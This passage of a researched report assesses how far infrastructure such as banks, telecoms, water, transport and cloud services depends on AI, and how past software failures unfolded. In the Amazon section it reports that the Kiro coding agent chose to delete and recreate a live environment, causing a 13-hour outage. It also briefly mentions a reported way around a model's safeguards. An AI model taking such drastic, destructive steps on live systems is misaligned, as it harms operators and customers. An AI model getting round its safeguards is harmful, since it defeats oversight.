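The 2% is a share of AI uses, not of decisions. A bank might have 50 AI systems, one of which scores 10 million payments a day by itself, while the other 49 each produce 1,000 summaries, forecasts or alerts a day for staff. Fully autonomous systems would then be 2% of the bank's AI but produce more than 99% of its AI outputs. A small share of systems could therefore make most of the decisions, though the survey doesn't show how often this happens at real banks.

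Regulators published a new edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on October 26. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators warn that the three samples aren't directly comparable. The 105 firms that completed the full survey also answered detailed questions about AI agents, and 80% had deployed some. The firms described what their agents do:

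- supporting people's decisions: 80%
- carrying out actions within predefined rules: 46%
- acting alone except where certain actions need approval: 22%
- starting and carrying out actions with little human involvement: 2%

The last figure is about two firms. Most of the agents help with office work or write code. Even counting plans for the next year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers. So most firms still don't use agents, the newest kind of AI, to move money, though a much older kind already decides whether customers' purchases go through.

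DIGIT describes these results as evidence of "growing dependence" on AI, but most of them measure whether firms use AI, not how much they depend on it. The survey's closest measure of dependence is materiality, a rating based on how many customers a system affects and how much it matters to the firm's decisions and finances. Firms rated 16% of their AI uses as highly material in 2024. But the rating doesn't show whether a firm could manage without a system, because even a highly material one can have an excellent fallback.

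More worryingly, outside companies provided 53% of the highly material systems in the 2026 survey, up from 35% two years earlier. If many banks buy fraud scores from the same company, a failure there could force them all to fall back on their rules at the same time. Only around half of the firms that completed the full survey reported monitoring their systems continuously. Fraud models need continuous monitoring more than most, because criminals change their behaviour to get past them.

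Banks use little AI to process a payment once it has been approved. They settle what they owe each other by changing balances in ledgers, which must be exactly right and involves no prediction. In the 2024 survey, the group that includes payment systems and exchanges had the lowest rate of AI use, at 57%. Some of those firms may use AI only for office work or to detect fraud.

### Telephone networks and data centres

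Mobile networks make even more decisions than banks, but simple formulas handle many of the fastest ones. A 4G base station decides about every millisecond which phones may send or receive data. A common method gives the next slot to the phone with the highest value of:

speed the phone could get now / average speed it has had recently

If phone A could now get 20 megabits per second and has averaged 10, it scores 2. If phone B could now get 8 but has averaged 2, it scores 4 and goes first. The formula favours phones whose signal is good at that moment but still gives the others a turn. Engineers wrote it, and it works well enough that there is little need to replace it with one produced by machine learning.

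Learned models are more useful for slower adjustments, such as how far an antenna tilts, when a moving phone should switch to the next mast, and which equipment to turn off at night. Suppose a mast has an extra transmitter for busy periods. A model predicts that only four phones will need it between 2 and 5 a.m., so the network turns it off and moves those phones to another transmitter. If 40 phones turn up, people get slow connections until the network turns the transmitter back on. If the model is unavailable, the operator can leave everything on, which wastes electricity but serves customers at least as well.

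There is little evidence of how many networks do this. The 3GPP group, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, has added ways for 5G equipment to exchange AI predictions about energy saving, traffic and phones' movements, but that doesn't mean anyone has turned these features on. Most of the detailed accounts come from equipment makers, who have the same incentives as the vendors behind the industrial surveys. The label "self-organising" is also an unreliable sign of AI, because many 4G functions described that way followed hand-written rules. A learned model that changes radio settings by itself is probably grade 3.

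Data-centre cooling is a clearer example of closed-loop control. At first, Google's staff manually carried out recommendations from neural networks. In 2018 Google announced that it had let the system control the cooling directly at several data centres, partly because acting on the recommendations took staff so much effort.

According to Google, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system then picks the combination that should use the least energy within a set of safety limits. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen combination against those limits before carrying it out. Operators can take back control at any time, and conventional rules then run the cooling as they did before.

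Google reported average savings of about 30% of cooling energy. Suppose a data centre's computers use 20 megawatts, and cooling them takes 2 megawatts under conventional control and 1.4 under the learned system. Losing the learned system would add 0.6 megawatts, less than 3% of the site's total use. The computers would stay cool, but the electricity bill would rise. This is grade 3 with a strong fallback, although the evidence is one company's account of its own product.

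Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, since AI needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications. A failure in one of these can disable an AI system's fallback as well as the system itself. For example, a bank that runs its fraud model and its backup rules in the same rented data centre could lose both if the cooling fails. In the 2026 UK survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of financial firms' reported relationships with such providers.

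### Water

A waterworks can detect leaks without machine learning. Engineers divide a town's pipes into districts and measure the flow into each one. Most people are asleep at 3 a.m., so if a district that normally draws 2 litres a second at that hour suddenly draws 5, a pipe has probably burst. Conventional software can catch this by raising an alarm when the flow exceeds a fixed threshold.

Locating the leak is the harder part. Water companies attach microphones to pipes because escaping water makes a steady hiss. Pumps, traffic and a neighbour's running tap also make noise, and a learned classifier can help distinguish these from a leak. It normally produces a list of places for a crew to investigate. If it stopped working, the crew would go back to listening along the pipe, and customers would still report water in the road. Repairs would take longer and the company would lose more water,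 so this is grade 2.

River water contains fine clay particles that are too light to settle, so plants that treat it for drinking add a coagulant, often an aluminium salt, which makes the particles clump together and sink. The right dose depends on how cloudy, warm and acidic the water is. Too little leaves the water cloudy, which makes disinfection less effective, and too much wastes money and can leave metal in the water. Operators traditionally find the dose with a jar test, stirring different amounts into a row of beakers to see which clears best. The test takes much of an hour, and after a storm the river may have changed by the time they finish.

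South Korea's state water company, K-water, uses machine-learning models to set the coagulant dose automatically at its Hwaseong treatment plant, south of Seoul. This example is better evidence than a vendor's brochure because K-water runs the plant and supplies the water. But public accounts of Hwaseong focus on savings in chemicals, electricity and staff time, and give much less detail about what happens when the models are wrong.

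A typical plant has several ways to catch a bad dose. Instruments measure cloudiness after the clumps have settled and again after the filters. If the water takes four hours to pass through the plant and then spends twelve in storage, operators have about 16 hours to notice a problem before the water reaches a tap. They can go back to jar tests, or to a formula that raises the dose in proportion to cloudiness. Dosing at a plant like this is grade 3. It could move towards grade 4 if automation let the company leave the plant unstaffed and nobody nearby had done a jar test for years.

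One plant is very weak evidence about the rest of the sector, because many waterworks are too small to employ anyone who could maintain such a model. Much of the current discussion is about generative AI instead. *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector*, a September 2026 guest column in Water Online by six specialists in water and security, describes a debate split between people who expect generative AI to transform nearly everything and people who fear that utilities will connect it to critical equipment. The specialists raise the practical question of what utilities should do with generative AI today. That question is more relevant to reports and customer emails than to a dosing model, which doesn't need language.

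### Transport

The collision-avoidance system ACAS X is probably the hardest example in this section to classify. Airliners carry equipment that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. Most still use an older system, TCAS II, which follows rules that people wrote. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed its successor, ACAS X, for the US Federal Aviation Administration and replaced most of those rules with a very large table of numbers.

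A computer calculated the table in advance. The developers described an encounter by its state *s*: the difference in height between the two aircraft, how fast each one is climbing or descending, the time until they pass, and the advice already given. They wrote down the probability that each state leads to each possible next state, allowing for pilots who react late or aircraft that turn unexpectedly. They also set costs, with a very high one for a near-collision and small ones for alerts and for changes of advice. The program then worked backwards from the moment the aircraft pass, using:

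Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Q, the total expected cost of giving advice *a* in state *s*, is the immediate cost C plus the average cost of what follows if the system gives the best advice from then on. The sum covers every possible next state s′, and the minimum covers every piece of advice a′ available there.

In flight, the system looks up the costs for its current situation about once a second. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages the costs over several states the aircraft could be in, then picks the advice with the lowest average. Suppose a near-collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01. If the chance of a near-collision is 4% without an alert and 0.5% with the instruction "climb", the expected cost is 0.04 without the alert and 0.015 with it (0.005 for the remaining risk plus 0.01 for the alert), so the system tells the pilots to climb. If the chances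 were only 1% and 0.1%, the expected costs would be 0.010 and 0.011, and the system would not alert yet.

The developers didn't fit the table to past encounters, so by the working definition of AI used so far, ACAS X is an optimiser, like the program that schedules power stations. But data still had some influence, because the developers tested the logic on millions of simulated encounters and adjusted the optimiser's penalties when they didn't like the results. Many of those encounters were generated by statistical models of how aircraft fly, which were built from radar recordings. The table is also about as hard to interpret as a neural network.

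The European Commission's guidelines are as unclear about ACAS X as they are about the power-station optimiser. It is more useful to check the system's properties one by one, because anyone assessing ACAS X needs three facts that the label "AI" doesn't convey: people wrote the model behind the table, the table doesn't change after installation, and nobody can follow the table by reading it.

A related experiment did use machine learning. Researchers including Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer trained neural networks to approximate the tables from a version for drones, which reduced the storage needed from gigabytes to a few megabytes. The networks give nearly the same advice as the tables, but they can be wrong where the tables are right.

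Pilots normally follow the advice by hand, though on some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can carry it out. If the system fails, air traffic controllers still keep aircraft apart, and pilots can watch for other aircraft through the window. In a sense, collision avoidance is a fallback for air traffic control. An aircraft can fly for some time without it, but with one less layer of protection against a rare and terrible collision.

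Railway signalling uses almost no machine learning. Its core is the interlocking, a controller that lets a signal show green only if the track ahead is empty, the points are locked in the right position, and no other train has permission to cross the route. Engineers write these conditions as logic and can check them for every relevant combination of trains and signals.

Modern systems also calculate where a train must start to brake. For a train moving at speed *v* that can slow down at a rate *b*, the stopping distance is:

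d = v² / 2b

A train travelling at 160 kilometres an hour, or 44.4 metres a second, needs about 1,410 metres to stop if it slows by 0.7 metres a second every second. The real calculation adds gradients, reaction times and safety margins, but it still uses physical equations. A learned estimate would have to be more accurate than an equation that is already good, and a small improvement would allow slightly shorter gaps between trains.

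Railways do use learned models for peripheral signalling tasks, such as using the current in a points motor to predict that the points are about to jam. Without such a model, engineers inspect the points on a schedule, so this is another grade 2 use.

Driverless taxis are at the opposite extreme. They use learned models to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, and couldn't drive without these models. The taxi company's dependence is therefore grade 4. Losing the taxis would be closer to an inconvenience for a city with buses, trains and human drivers, at least until driverless taxis carry a large share of its passengers.

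### Comparing the sectors

The grades below refer to the service as a whole.

| Function | Technique | Use | Fallback | Grade | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather and hurricane forecasts | Neural networks | Advisory | Physics-based models and forecasters | 2 | Strong; published error figures |
| Card fraud scoring | Tree ensembles, neural networks | Closed-loop | Hand-written rules | 3 | Good on use, weak on fallback |
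| Settlement between banks | Ledgers | No learned part | Not applicable | None | Indirect |
| Radio network tuning | Rules; some learned models | Both | Fixed settings | 3 where learned and closed-loop | Thin; mostly from vendors |
| Data centre cooling | Neural networks at Google | Closed-loop | Conventional control | 3 | One company's account |
| Leak detection | Thresholds; learned classifiers | Advisory | Night flows, crews, customers | 2 | Thin |
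| Chemical dosing | Learned models at Hwaseong | Closed-loop | Jar tests, simple formulas | 3 | One plant |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS X) | Table from an optimiser | Advice to pilots; sometimes the autopilot | Air traffic control, pilots | None, if an optimiser isn't AI | Good on design |
| Railway signalling | Logic and braking equations | No learned part | Not applicable | None | Good on design |

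None of these services is clearly at grade 4. Card fraud scoring comes closest, and three features seem to encourage dependence on it. There are too many decisions for people to make, they happen too fast for people to check, and each mistake costs so little that a bank can tolerate thousands a day. Once a bank accepts these conditions, its staff effectively can't take over from the model, and only another program can replace it.

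The other cases suggest that low stakes matter more than speed. A railway interlocking also makes fast, frequent decisions, but one error could kill hundreds of people, and railways have kept learned models out of it. Errors in hurricane forecasts can also have serious consequences, and NHC has kept people in charge of the forecasts even though a learned model now often beats its official one.

For AI to be used, the task also has to be too complex for a simple formula. A base station's choice of which phone to serve next is frequent, fast and low-stakes, yet a one-line formula handles it. No such formula detects fraud or the sound of a leaking pipe. This pattern is based on about nine cases, several of them poorly documented, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding.

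Small mistakes can also do serious harm if many happen at once. A fraud model that wrongly refuses one honest payment costs the bank a few pounds. If a bad update makes the same model refuse a tenth of 10 million payments in a day, a million purchases fail, and the backup rules won't take over until someone notices that the model is still running but making errors.

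## Does infrastructure depend on AI if AI only wrote or maintains its software?

Suppose a water company asks an LLM to write the control program for its tank. The LLM produces two rules, one that starts the pump at 2 metres and one that stops it at 4. Engineers check the rules and install them on a controller that has no connection to the LLM. The program contains no learned component and would behave the same if a person had written it, so none of the four grades of dependence applies. The company might still need the LLM to change the program later.

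AI can affect conventional software in three ways. It can write code that later runs without any model, as in the tank example. An agent can configure, patch or monitor a system from outside. Or a supplier's product can send data over the network to a model on somebody else's computers and act on the reply. In that last case the product does have a learned component, but the operator can't examine it. An inspector who looked only at the running system would get an incomplete picture each time:

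| Route | What the inspector would see | What the inspector would miss | If the model disappeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-written code | Ordinary code, with no model file and no calls to a model | Who or what wrote it, and whether anyone understands it | No change until the code needs a repair |
| AI agent that maintains the system | New settings, updates and log entries under some account's name | Whether a person or an agent chose each change, unless the agent has its own account | The last settings stay in place; repairs and alerts slow down |
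| Outside model called over the network | Encrypted traffic to the supplier's address | Which model answers, since the supplier may pass the request on | The feature fails at once, unless the supplier has another model ready |

### Code that AI wrote

One of the best-documented examples is Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript and gets more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which rules out many memory errors. The translation took 11 days in May, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once, and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. He created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he isn't a neutral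 source.

For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version. Two others, which saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. Bun's existing tests then ran more than a million checks on the result. The translation still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one of them, a safety check in the Zig code also performed a step the program needed. The matching Rust check is left out of the finished version of a program, so that step was lost, although the developers' test version ran correctly.

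The project shows that one engineer with AI can translate a very large program in under two weeks, but it isn't evidence that any utility has used AI this way. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely says such a project needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily. Many waterworks have none of these. Bun's developers can also release a fix within a day or so, while a fault in a remote pumping station may have to wait for the next maintenance visit.

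Leaders at Amazon, a major cloud provider, set a goal for 80% of its developers to use its AI coding tool every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. That goal measures use of the tool, not how much of the code it writes reaches customers. Microsoft has tested a coding agent on the core of .NET, which many other companies' programs run on. A SCADA product built on .NET would inherit any changes Microsoft accepted from the agent, even if the SCADA vendor had never used AI. The 2026 Bank of England survey found that British financial firms also use agents to write code. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for utilities or for the makers of PLCs and SCADA systems.

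Inspecting the finished product wouldn't fill that gap. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wanted to know whether his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, contained the Rust version of Bun, so he searched the program file for readable text. He found "Bun v1.4.0", a version that Bun's developers had not yet formally released. This was good evidence of which version he had, but he knew that AI had written it only because Sumner had said so.

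### Agents that change live systems

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to companies in most infrastructure sectors. In February 2026 the Financial Times linked an AWS interruption to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to The Decoder, the newspaper's four sources said that engineers had let Kiro change a customer-facing system in mid-December. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Several employees also described a second incident involving another Amazon AI tool.

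In what GeekWire called an unusual public rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, had failed, and only in one of Amazon's 39 regions. The company had received no customer inquiries about the failure, and it called the report of a second AWS incident "entirely false".

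The two accounts of the December incident are partly compatible, because Amazon's statement doesn't deny that Kiro made the change. The agent chose a deletion that the permissions allowed. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done it, but most engineers would probably have tried something less drastic first. Amazon also sells Kiro, which gives it a reason to prefer the explanation about permissions. Its remedy, mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems, makes sense under either explanation.

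The case is weak evidence of danger to infrastructure, because customers lost a spending report but kept their computing services. It is more useful for showing what an inspector could learn afterwards. The logs would record which account deleted the environment, but if the agent had been using an engineer's account, they would list the engineer.

People with full access to internal records can still disagree about AI's part in a failure. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported in March that Amazon's shopping site had suffered four serious incidents in a week. An internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved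 AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Such advisory use would leave no trace in the website's software.

Bun's developers use a more cautious arrangement, in which people review the repairs Claude proposes. An automatic tester feeds Bun's parsers unusual inputs around the clock and sends any bugs it finds to Claude. By July, Claude had proposed around 15 repairs this way. Some of the UK infrastructure companies in the Bridewell survey also use AI to respond to security incidents, but the survey's figures don't show how many let it act without approval.

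### One model behind many products

Suppose 20 utilities each use a product that calls an outside model, and each model fails on one day in 100. If the products call 20 different models that fail independently, there are an average of 0.2 failures a day, and the chance that all 20 fail on the same day is practically zero. If every product calls the same model, the average is still 0.2 a day, but all 20 utilities lose the model at once on one day in 100. Each utility would report the same reliability in both cases, but it could count on its neighbours for help only in the first.

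Something close to this happened on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because it had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for all customers. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* explains that all customers shared one service, so it was impractical to separate users by nationality. Fable didn't return until the start of July.

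The disruption could have been much worse. Fable had been on the market for three days, so few companies are likely to have relied on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. The law firm Steptoe concluded that nothing critical should depend on a single model, but a second model is a reliable fallback only if somebody has tested the product with it.

Operators may not know that they share a model. Anthropic says the IT services company DXC plans to integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. A bank could then depend on Anthropic without a contract with it. If the bank's backup supplier also used Claude, both suppliers' products could stop working at the same time. A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's parts, could reveal the shared dependency if suppliers listed the models their products call.

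Cloud services can cause the same kind of shared failure without any AI, as a 15-hour AWS outage did in October 2025. A faulty update to a shared model might be harder to handle than an outage because, as with the bank's fraud model, it might not trigger the fallbacks.

Lee, of the security company Dragos, expects some AI vendors to fail or merge. He advises operators to ask what happens to their service if a vendor goes bankrupt or changes hands, and how their suppliers would cope without the AI they use. Coping without AI may get harder over time. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace workers, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to step in.

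### The Pentagon's search for Claude

Few organisations have had to find every place where they use one company's AI. The Pentagon had to in 2026, after it refused contract terms Anthropic insisted on against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

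A March 6 Pentagon memo gave military commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors had to stop using them on defence work. The Pentagon would consider exemptions only for critical national security work with "no viable alternative". At the time, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems.

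The search went slowly. A second memo, in April, moved the deadline to September 29, and the Air Force didn't issue its own order until May 21. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems, report back by August 1 and remove them by September 1. Finding every use could be difficult, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), because software companies often subcontract to one another or build on each other's products, so users may not know that an application relies on Claude.

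The contractors reported their own use through an online form, so the results were limited by what they knew about their suppliers. Federal contracting rules allow for some gaps in that knowledge. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the standard clause for federal supply-chain orders requires a contractor to make a "reasonable inquiry" and report any banned product it finds within three business days.

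The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models by September 10. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model". The 90% presumably refers to uses that officials knew about. For example, if they knew of 200 uses and had moved 180, they would report 90%, but if another 40 were hidden in subcontractors' software, the true share would be 75%. None of these accounts gives the number of uses the search found or missed.

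So the Pentagon could find and replace its main uses of Claude, given about six months, but it's unclear whether it could find every use. Michael said that military users liked the replacements better, though he had a strong interest in saying so. Even if they did, a replacement that takes months to install can't serve as a fallback when a model disappears overnight, as Fable did.

The laboratory's order also covered products from Anthropic's subsidiaries. Read literally, the order would include Bun, which Anthropic owns but which contains no AI model. Yet it would apparently let the laboratory keep a controller program that Claude had written for another company.

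### Does it matter who wrote the code?

One view is that only the finished code matters. A processor carries out an instruction the same way whoever wrote it, and engineers rely on compilers, programs that translate their code into machine instructions, without regarding the power grid as dependent on compilers. The June shutdown happened to test this view. A pre-release version of Fable had done much of the work on the Rust version of Bun, which Anthropic put into Claude Code on June 17, five days after switching Fable off for its customers. Bun ran normally, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed" the change.

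But knowing where code came from helps people judge how to check it. Compilers follow fixed rules and have had decades of testing, while an LLM can make a different mistake each time. In Bun, Claude left a temporary number in place that cut the limit on long filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit. People leave such things behind too. They rarely produce a million lines in 11 days, though, and a reviewer who read 1,000 lines an hour would need 25 working weeks to get through that much. Sumner read a lot of the code himself but relied mainly on tests and on other copies of Claude, which may have the same blind spots as the copy that wrote it. (Mathematical proofs that code behaves correctly, which AI can now help to write, would be stronger evidence than either.)

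An infrastructure operator may buy its main controller and its backup from different vendors so that one bug can't stop both. If both vendors wrote their software with the same LLM, the two products could contain the same mistake.

Upkeep matters for a simpler reason, which is that software needs repairs. Suppose a vendor relies on an LLM to maintain its product, the product needs an urgent repair about once every 60 days at random, and the vendor loses the LLM for 18 days, roughly as long as Fable was unavailable. The chance that at least one urgent repair comes up in that time is:

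1 − e^(−18/60) = 26%

Whether the vendor can then fix the fault depends on how well its staff understand the code. Bun's developers could probably fix it, because the translation closely follows their original code and Sumner says the new version feels very similar to work with. A vendor that had generated its product from scratch and had no engineers who understood it might have to leave the fault in place until the LLM was available again.

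The finished code therefore determines whether a service needs AI today, and the tank controller does not need it. How long a service could keep running without AI depends on who can repair its code. An operator could test this by asking its vendor to fix a small bug without AI and timing the work.

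## Have infrastructure failures come from AI or from ordinary software?

Most of the big infrastructure failures that investigators have traced to software came from conventional code. Typically, a programmer's mistake sat unnoticed for months or years until an unusual input exposed it. Machine-learning components have so far caused smaller disruptions, or ones that are harder to see. This is only weak evidence that AI is safer, because infrastructure still relies mostly on conventional software.

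### The 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, the largest blackout in North American history cut power to as many as 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). It started in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran its control room on a General Electric system from 1995. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, gives a minute-by-minute account.

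The alarm program, which alerted operators when a line shut down or a reading passed a fixed limit, stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. while processing one alarm. New readings piled up, and at 2:41 the program's server failed. A backup server took over automatically, but the program was still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen and nobody checked with the operators.

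FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm program, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean all was well. Starting at 3:05, three major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. Neighbouring companies phoned about the trouble, but the operators discounted the calls because they didn't match what was on their screens. The remaining lines carried more and more power until one of them shut down at 4:06 and set off the cascade.

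The regional coordinator, MISO, could have warned them, but its state estimator was not working for most of the afternoon. An analyst had switched off the estimator's automatic timer while fixing a data problem and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

The Register (2004) reported that engineers took about eight weeks to find the bug in the alarm program and had to slow the program down to reproduce it. The bug was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes act at almost the same time. Here, both had written to the same data within milliseconds of each other.

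In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC declined to count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blamed the decisions of people and organisations. That view has some merit, because FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before and the company had let trees grow into its power lines. But working alarms would have given the operators about 40 minutes to act. The inquiry found that by 3:46 p.m., even cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have been too late.

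### Three failures from 2023 to 2025

On August 28, 2023, the program that Britain's air traffic control company, NATS, uses to process airlines' flight plans failed. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

The program had to work out where each flight would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point, then searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. The first two candidates didn't, because a European system had added them later. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain a DVL, but it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program matched the two and calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace long before entering it. It then shut itself down, as its designers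 intended, to keep corrupt data away from controllers. The backup system received the same plan, made the same calculation and shut down too, about 20 seconds after the first system had started processing the plan.

Staff could type in about 60 plans an hour, while the program handled about 800 in a busy hour. The panel found no safety incidents, but the failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. If the program had been a learned one, this would count as grade 4 dependence, because the manual fallback could carry less than a tenth of the normal load. Staff already retyped the few plans that the program rejected on an ordinary day, so if it had rejected this one too and kept running, the problem might have taken only a few minutes of typing to fix.

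CrowdStrike's failure on July 19, 2024, spread much further. The company sells security software, and a faulty file it sent to customers put more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of crashes and restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost the use of computers.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the bug. Files of this type could set conditions on 21 pieces of information about a computer's activity, but the program on the computer supplied only 20. In every test, and in the first files that CrowdStrike released, the 21st condition was a wildcard that accepted anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. One of the new conditions on July 19 required checking that value, so the program tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and crashed. Because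 it ran in the core of Windows, it crashed the whole computer.

The product also contains machine-learning models, so a survey would rightly record it as AI-enabled. But the faulty file held patterns written by CrowdStrike's engineers, which the company describes as "separate and distinct" from the product's AI. CrowdStrike advertises that AI and so has an interest in clearing it of blame, but its account is convincing because it identifies the exact mismatch and builds on a crash analysis that Microsoft published separately.

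The AWS outage of October 2025 began with another race condition. Computers find an online service by looking up its name in a directory, the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numerical address. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how automation emptied the directory entry for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on:

1. One program regularly writes new plans for the directory, and three copies of a second program put them into effect.
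2. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into unusually long delays.
3. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
4. The slow copy finally applied its plan, which was by now very old, over the newer one.
5. The clean-up deleted that old plan while it was in use, which left the entry with no addresses at all.

The automation couldn't repair the empty entry, so engineers did it by hand. They restored the directory in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14. During the outage, AWS's system for managing its servers had lost track of many of them. It tried to re-register them all at once, but the attempts timed out, and engineers had no established procedure for this. Later, an automatic health check removed working machines from service because their network settings hadn't arrived yet. Most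 of the outage therefore came from failures in other conventional software that continued after engineers had fixed the original fault.

### The Iberian blackout

Software had a smaller part in the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. People immediately began spreading rumours about saboteurs and hackers, not AI. Euronews (2025) found no evidence for claims of a terrorist attack or a cyberattack by Russia, Morocco or North Korea. By May, it reported, some people were accusing nuclear companies of causing the blackout to show how fragile the grid was.

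In March 2026, ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, published the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*. The 49-member panel found no single cause for the blackout, though the main problem was voltage control. None of the factors described in the report involves a learned component.

A power station can pull the local voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which is power that flows back and forth in an alternating current without doing useful work. Wind and solar farms in Spain absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output:

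reactive power absorbed = k × power output

The formula doesn't include the voltage. Suppose *k* is 0.2 and solar farms cut their output by 500 MW. They then absorb 100 fewer units of reactive power, and the voltage rises even if it is already too high. Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW just before the collapse, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Protective equipment then began disconnecting generators because the voltage was too high. Each disconnected generator stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further, and more than 2,500 MW of generation was lost in about 78 seconds.

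Operators could have absorbed more reactive power with devices called shunt reactors, but these had to be switched by hand. Only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32 p.m., a minute before the blackout. The automatic emergency plan worked as designed, but it was meant for a shortage of generation. It disconnected customers, which does not lower high voltage.

The panel wants grid operators to automate the reactors and wants generators to respond to voltage. Ordinary feedback control can do both, so the remedy in this case is more conventional automation.

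### Failures involving learned components

The best-documented failure of a learned component in an essential service involves a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. The medical-records company Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression, a method that is disputed as a form of AI under EU law.

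In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 (67%) of these cases. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. A model's AUC is the chance that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so random scores would get 0.5. This model's AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Other outside evaluations found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

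One likely weakness was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so some of the model's correct warnings would have come too late to be useful.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on about 227,000 patient visits at four US health systems:

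| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method | Logistic regression | Boosted trees, adjusted to each site's patients |
| AUC at the four sites | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis, if the model catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |
| Users in August 2025, according to Epic | More than 100 organisations | 95 organisations with 731 hospitals |

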